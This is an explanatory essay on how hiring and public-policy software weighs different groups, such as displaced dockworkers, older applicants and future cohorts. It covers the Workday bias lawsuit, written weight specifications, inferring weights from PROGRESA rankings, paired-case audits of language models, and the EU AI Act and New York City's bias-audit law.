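The most important test of these rules is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023. He alleged that employers using Workday had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

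In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, and more than 15,000 other applicants have chosen to join. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss a claim that Workday's software uses signs of disability, including gaps in employment, to screen people out. Sellers reports that the claims of workers over 40 also remain. If the disability claim succeeds, it could limit penalties for employment gaps in general, but the judge has decided only that it can go ahead.

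On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to stop other applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its two filings. Workday argues that employers made the decisions and chose whether to switch on the disputed features, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined. It also points out that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained don't include it. Nobody can therefore use those data to tell whether the software harmed older people.

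Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect, since most applications end in rejection or silence. A useful comparison would show how often older and younger applicants got these outcomes at each set of employers.

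The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. It has not yet ruled on whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### Whether an employer owes anything to future workers

A regional government has some responsibility for everyone who will live in the region, including people who will start work in thirty years. A warehouse company has a much narrower role. It has invited particular people to apply, and they have spent time applying and may have turned down other work while they waited. They therefore have a claim to be assessed honestly and on relevant grounds, which someone who might apply in 2056 doesn't yet have.

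Future workers may still matter to what a company should do. If every firm waits for others to train beginners, experienced staff will eventually be scarce, which is a particular worry now that firms are hiring fewer young people into AI-exposed jobs. A firm that gives unfamiliar applicants a chance may also learn something that helps people who apply elsewhere later. Because the firm bears the cost and gets only part of the benefit, it will probably give fewer of these applicants a chance than would be best for everyone.

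This is a better reason for public support than for a duty on each employer. A firm that explores at its own expense may lose business to one that doesn't. A government can share the cost, for instance by subsidising displaced workers' wages while employers find out what the workers can do.

Present applicants might object to exploration, since someone with a better predicted chance of being hired can lose an interview so that the firm can learn more about others. But having the highest score doesn't entitle anyone to an interview, especially when the model has much less data on the other applicants. In the Fortune 500 data, both models also selected applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose, so adding the bonus would still have improved on the firm's existing practice. The objection would be stronger if the firm kept interviewing people it had good reason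 to expect to fail.

Vendors of hiring software have a wider responsibility than most of their customers, because one misjudgement of a dockworker can affect her applications to many employers. Discrimination law may not help her, because the people the software keeps rejecting need not share a protected trait. Letting applicants retake a test sooner, or using different evidence for different employers, would give her a second chance without giving anyone else less weight.

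## Writing the weights down and testing for them

Most of the systems described so far don't show how much weight they give anyone. A language model may apply a discount rate that doesn't appear in its answer, and hiring software may mark down an employment gap only because past recruiters did. Someone can write the weights down before an agency uses the system, or an auditor can try to infer them from its decisions afterwards. Auditing is much easier with written weights, because an auditor who finds that the system counts a later gain at half its value can call this an error only if someone has decided how much it should count.

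### What a written specification has to settle

A specification for the port has to settle everything that could change the recommendation even if the facts and forecasts stay the same. The entries below are invented, and another region could reasonably choose different ones.

| Question | Entry for the port |
|---|---|
| Who counts? | The dockworkers, the taxpayers who would compensate them, and everyone who starts work in the region within 40 years, born or not. Results appear separately for each group. |
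| Over what period? | 40 years, with a subtotal for the first ten |
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0 |
| Elasticity of marginal value (η) | 1, applied to household income before the loss |
| Uncertain gains | Multiply each gain by its estimated probability, and add nothing to the discount rate for risk |
| Which losses need compensation? | Each dockworker's measured loss of earnings, paid from taxes |
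| What can block the plan? | The cranes cannot start until the region has set the money aside |
| Who approved these values? | The regional assembly, by a recorded vote, with a review after five years |
| When does a person decide? | An official always makes the final decision. If the result changes at any η between 0.5 and 1.5, the system reports both results and recommends neither. |

Suppose again that the dockworkers live on 60 percent of the average income and that incomes grow by 1.5 percent a year. Forecasters give the newcomers an 80 percent chance of gaining the $300 million. If nobody compensates the dockworkers, their weighted loss is $167 million and the expected weighted gain is $154 million, so the plan fails by $13 million. If taxpayers on average incomes pay the dockworkers the full $100 million, the taxpayers' loss has a weight of 1 and the plan passes by $54 million.

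Compensation also affects whether the system may recommend anything. Without compensation, the result changes at an η of about 0.91. That is inside the range in the last row, so the official would see two results and no recommendation. With compensation, the plan passes at any η up to about 1.96. If the specification left the compensation entry blank, two careful analysts could agree on δ, η and every forecast and still send the region different advice.

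A rule that can block a plan needs careful wording because it effectively gives one kind of loss infinite weight. If the region banned any uncompensated loss, one dockworker left $1 short could block a $300 million gain. The rule in the table is less strict because the region can satisfy it by setting money aside.

The first entry leaves out dockworkers at neighbouring ports, who may lose their jobs if this port takes business from theirs. That omission may be a mistake, but those workers can at least read the list and object.

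An employment service that uses software to rank jobseekers has to decide and record whether a job counts as a success only if it pays nearly as much as the old one, how many years of results to include, and whether the same improvement counts equally for everybody. The cut-offs in Austria's AMAS were public, but they determined who got help without showing whose gains counted for more.

### Working out the weights from past decisions

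A programme may put one group first because it gives that group's welfare more weight or because that group would benefit more. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) presents a method for distinguishing the two. The method estimates how much each household would benefit, compares these estimates with the programme's ranking of households, and solves for the weights that best explain the ranking.

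Suppose a cash payment would add 10 units to one household's wellbeing and 20 to another's, and officials put the second household first. They may be weighing both households equally, or they may be giving the second only 0.6 times the weight of the first, since 0.6 × 20 = 12, which is still more than 10.

With several kinds of benefit, the formula is:

value of helping a household = *w* × (α + β₁*v*₁ + β₂*v*₂ + …)

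Here *w* is the household's weight, and each *v* is the programme's estimated effect on one outcome, such as spending or health. Each β is how much the policy values that outcome, and α is the value of giving the help regardless of its measured effects. A household with a higher value should come earlier in the ranking, apart from random errors. The researchers choose the *w*, α and β that make the actual ranking most likely.

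They applied this to PROGRESA, which the Mexican government launched in 1997 to give cash to poor families. Payments averaged 197 pesos a month, then about $20. Within poor villages, households qualified based on a poverty score. The government started payments in 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and in 186 others in 2000, so researchers could measure the effects by comparing the two groups. On average, the programme raised household consumption by about 16 percent and slightly reduced young children's sick days. It had little effect on school attendance.

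*The hidden values in government policy decisions* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) reports that indigenous households ranked about 60 percent higher than similar households, but also gained much more from the money. After allowing for this difference in gains, the paper estimates that the ranking gave indigenous households only about 0.84 times the weight of similar households, with a plausible range of 0.80 to 0.96. If the programme had weighed everyone equally, indigenous households would have ranked even higher.

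The finding of a lower weight is less secure than that range suggests. The main analysis measures consumption in logarithms, which is equivalent to setting η at 1. The weight on indigenous households rose above that on similar households when Björkegren and colleagues counted every peso equally (an η of 0), and also when they used only the list of who qualified instead of the full ranking. In both versions, the apparent favouritism was still much smaller than the ranking alone suggests. So the larger gains explain much of the priority, and perhaps all of it, but whether the remaining weight is above or below 1 depends on the analyst's assumptions. The same would be true of an audit that compared poor dockworkers with richer newcomers.

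Other weights were easier to detect. A household got about 14 percent more weight than one with twice its income. Households whose head had finished middle school got less than half the weight of those whose head had not.

Such estimates let people compare a programme with what they want from it. In 2023 the researchers surveyed 429 residents of Mexico, who on average would have given indigenous households about 7 percent more weight than others. A revised poverty score from 2003 implied almost the same preference. An agency can make this comparison before adopting a proposal. Björkegren and colleagues add that a civil society group could make it without officials' permission if it had data on who benefits.

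The full method also needs a fact about people that affects how much they benefit but gives no reason to value them more. Otherwise weights alone could explain any ranking. For PROGRESA, the researchers used family composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. In a study of retraining, the distance from a worker's home to the college might work. Age would not work, because it affects how long a worker can use a new skill and may also be a reason to favour one worker over another.

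Employers mostly want good hires, so for them Björkegren and colleagues suggest replacing the estimated benefit with predicted performance. If a firm interviews recent graduates with predicted scores of at least 60 but requires at least 80 from displaced workers, it acts as if it multiplied displaced workers' scores by 0.75.

### An audit of an advisory system

An auditor can test an advisory system with invented cases, so she needs no data on past beneficiaries. Suppose the region buys a system that recommends for or against automation plans, and the supplier won't explain how it works. The auditor describes the port, with a $100 million loss for the dockworkers today and a certain gain for 10,000 newcomers in 30 years, then repeats the test, changing only the size of the gain.

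At $300 million the system recommends against the plan, and at $600 million it recommends in favour. She tries amounts in between and finds that the recommendation changes at $450 million. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so she asks repeatedly at each amount and looks for the amount at which half the answers favour the plan.

The gain has to be 4.5 times the loss, as if the system discounted the gain by 5.1 percent a year over 30 years (1.051^30 ≈ 4.5). But the newcomers are about 2.6 times as rich as the dockworkers, so the system may be responding to their wealth instead of the date.

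She therefore runs a second test in which the gainers receive the money today and are as rich as the newcomers would be. The recommendation now changes at $200 million, so a dollar to these people counts half as much as a dollar to a dockworker because of their income. Delaying the gain by 30 years divides its weight by a further 2.25 (450 ÷ 200), which is equivalent to a discount of about 2.7 percent a year.

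The first test could not have shown this, because it measures only the combined effect of income and date. The table compares three systems that give the same result in that test. In the last column, the losers are harbour pilots who earn three times the average income, and the gainers are people living 30 years from now on half of today's average income.

| How the system weighs gains | Gain needed: newcomers in 30 years | Gain needed: equally rich people today | Gain needed: poor people in 30 years |
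|---|---|---|---|
| By date only, at 5.1% a year | $450 million | $100 million | $450 million |
| By income only, with η at 1.57 | $450 million | $450 million | $6 million |
| By both, with η at 0.72 and 2.7% a year | $450 million | $200 million | $61 million |

In the pilots' case, one system would approve the software for a gain of $6 million, and another would require a gain 75 times as large. An official who had seen only the first column might think it didn't matter which system the region bought.

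The auditor can also check the results against the specification. With δ at 0 and η at 1, the recommendation should change at about $260 million in both of her tests. The system's actual threshold is higher than that when the gain comes later and lower when it comes today. The system therefore gives some weight to the date, which should have none, and too little to the dockworkers' poverty.

Even the 2.7 percent may not be pure time preference. The auditor said the gain was certain, but the system might still treat it as only 44 percent likely, which would also multiply the required amount by 2.25. Changing the date of the gain helps to distinguish these explanations. A steady yearly discount would put the turning point at about $262 million for a gain in ten years and $343 million for one in twenty. If the turning point is already $450 million for a gain due next year, the length of the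 wait does not explain it.

The auditor needs a separate test for whether the system's decisions depend on who gains. People who are ten today will be 40 when the money arrives, so the auditor can compare gains to them with gains to people not yet born, keeping the date and incomes the same. If the system requires a larger gain when the unborn group receives it, it is responding to whether people exist now.

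She should also vary the number of people. A gain of $450 million could mean $45,000 each for 10,000 people or $30,000 each for 15,000. A system that limits how much small gains can add up to might accept the first plan and reject the second. A single discount rate would describe such a system badly.

### Changing one detail at a time

A paired-case test gives a system two versions of a case that differ in one detail. Social scientists and government agencies have used these tests, which researchers call correspondence experiments, for at least fifty years to study discrimination by people. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tried the method on eight language models, all now old.

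One study used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of a recorded interview. Researchers made eight versions of each application, changing names, pronouns and other signs of identity to suggest a man or woman who was Asian, Black, Hispanic or white. AI models rated each version from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). They generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to minority applicants than to white ones.

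The researchers also asked the models to identify the race and gender of the altered applicants, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90 percent of the time. Without this check, equal ratings might only mean that the models had missed the change.

The same method could fill a gap in the evidence on displaced workers. An auditor could take real applications for warehouse jobs and write three versions of each, in which the applicant still works at a port, lost that job to automation last month, or lost it to automation a year ago. Comparing the first two would measure the effect of the layoff, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of a year without work. A fourth version could leave the year out of work unexplained, to test whether giving the reason helps the applicant.

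The results would be harder to interpret than those for names. A name does not affect how well somebody can teach, but a year away from work might affect how well somebody can drive a forklift. A lower score would therefore show that a penalty exists, not that it is unjustified. Age is even harder to test, because a 22-year-old cannot have the 30 years' experience of an older dockworker. The auditor could list only the last ten years of work in both versions and change the year the applicant left school.

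A system can also pass a paired-case test and still disadvantage a group. If it deletes names before scoring, changing the name has no effect, but a home address or a former employer may lower the scores of many people in the group.

### Cases with a known right answer

If a model often fails to notice which of two applicants is better qualified, its unequal treatment of displaced workers may partly be error, and an audit can mistake that error for a weight. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, therefore built pairs of résumés for particular jobs in which one candidate was clearly better. Many models could not consistently choose that candidate. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models did not reliably decline to choose.

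In some policy cases, the answer also doesn't depend on the weights. If one plan leaves the dockworkers and the newcomers each $10,000 better off than another plan does, and affects nobody else, any positive weights favour the first. A system that often recommends the second is not applying consistent weights, so the auditor has little reason to calculate an implied discount rate.

A written specification creates many more such cases. If the region tells the system to use δ = 0 and η = 1, the system should reject a guaranteed gain of $240 million in 30 years and accept one of $280 million. The auditor can test this without having an opinion on whether η should be 1.

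### How audits go wrong

Rewording the prompt can change the result. In the port audit, the turning point might be $450 million when the prompt says "displaced workers" but $330 million when it says "workers affected by modernisation". The implied rate would then be 5.1 or 4.1 percent, and the auditor should report both. In Gaebler and colleagues' audit, the pattern stayed much the same when they reworded the instructions, told the model to follow anti-discrimination rules, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. But they ran these checks on only one model, and some other studies of language models found disparities in the opposite direction, so a reassuring audit of teaching applications is weak evidence about warehouse jobs.

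The reasons a system gives may not match what it does. If its report says it discounted the newcomers' gain at 3 percent and made no other adjustment, the recommendation should change at $243 million, not $450 million. People's stated reasons can also mislead. PROGRESA's policy documents stressed poor children's health and education, yet Björkegren and colleagues estimate that effects on health and schooling account for less than 1 percent of the value implied by the ranking. This doesn't show that officials were insincere, because the estimates are imprecise and officials may have been content to let parents make those choices.

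An audit that measures only the average effect of displacement can miss a penalty on one group. Suppose software takes six points off displaced applicants over 55 and adds two points for younger ones, and there are three times as many younger displaced applicants as older ones. The average effect is zero, but the older workers still lose their interviews. An audit can also mislead if it leaves out the characteristic that matters. If officials favour one ethnic group and the auditor has data only on income, this can look like a preference for people at a certain income level.

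The hardest problem for questions about later generations is the lack of data on long-run outcomes. The PROGRESA analysis assumes that any effect it does not measure is either zero or not valued, and its results come from a survey in November 1999, little more than a year after payments began. If officials gave some households priority because they expected the children to earn more as adults, that expectation would wrongly appear in the audit as a higher weight.

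Suppose an employment service treats a 19-year-old and a 55-year-old as equally strong candidates for its last training place. In data covering the three years after training, people like either of them gain $10,000, so the service seems to weigh them equally. But if the 19-year-old will gain another $20,000 later in her career, the service is giving the 55-year-old three times her weight. An auditor can add a forecast of later earnings, but the implied weight will then be only as reliable as the forecast.

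### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems by risk, treats many hiring and benefits systems as high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of a system that affects which jobseekers an employer hears about, and its *Essential Services* page includes systems that help authorities grant, deny, reduce or reclaim benefits. A tool like AMAS could fall into either category, depending on how the employment service used it.

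The main duties for these systems will not apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them, partly because there were too few technical standards for companies to follow. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards, on quality management.

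The high-risk rules give some older systems more time and exempt others. If a warehouse company starts using screening software before December 2027, the rules will cover the software only if its design later changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

Once the rules apply, the supplier will have to write technical documentation for regulators. According to the European Commission's *Annex 4* page, this must cover "what the system is designed to optimise for", the relevance of the parameters, and the main design choices and assumptions. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring written weights. The documentation could reveal an explicit rule that favours applicants under 25. It may reveal less about software that learned from past recruiters, because the supplier can truthfully write that the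 software predicts interview decisions. A penalty for employment gaps would appear only if the section on parameters were detailed enough.

Public bodies, and private firms that provide public services, must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what the assessment must cover, including the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, the arrangements for human oversight and what happens if the harm occurs. An employment service could name older displaced workers as one of those groups, but it would not have to state how it weighs their losses against other people's gains. An ordinary private employer would not normally have to make the assessment.

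The 2026 changes should make some audits easier. They let suppliers and users of AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases.

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to hiring software since July 2023 and does not cover public benefits. Employers who use such software to classify or recommend candidates need an independent "bias audit", which must publish an impact ratio for each race and gender category:

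impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most often selected group

If the software selects 10 percent of men and 7 percent of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.7. US federal guidance treats a ratio of 0.8 or lower as a warning sign, but the city's law does not require the employer to act on it. Gaebler and colleagues add that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and that only nineteen audits appeared in the law's first six months.

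The ratio can also depend on where the employer sets the cut-off. In the Texas applications, before the researchers changed any names, GPT-3.5 gave the top rating to Black and Hispanic applicants more often than to white ones. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants did better, and with a cut-off of 3, the groups were nearly equal. Some of these differences may be chance. Software that rejected everyone with a year out of work could still have a ratio of 1 in every category if such gaps were equally common in each.

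Neither law requires anyone to disclose how a system weighs present workers against later cohorts. A language model that advised the region on the port would probably fall outside both laws, because it neither selects job applicants nor decides who gets benefits. The region could still use the contract to require the completed specification, a record of every change to the instructions, and permission for outside auditors to test the system on their own cases.
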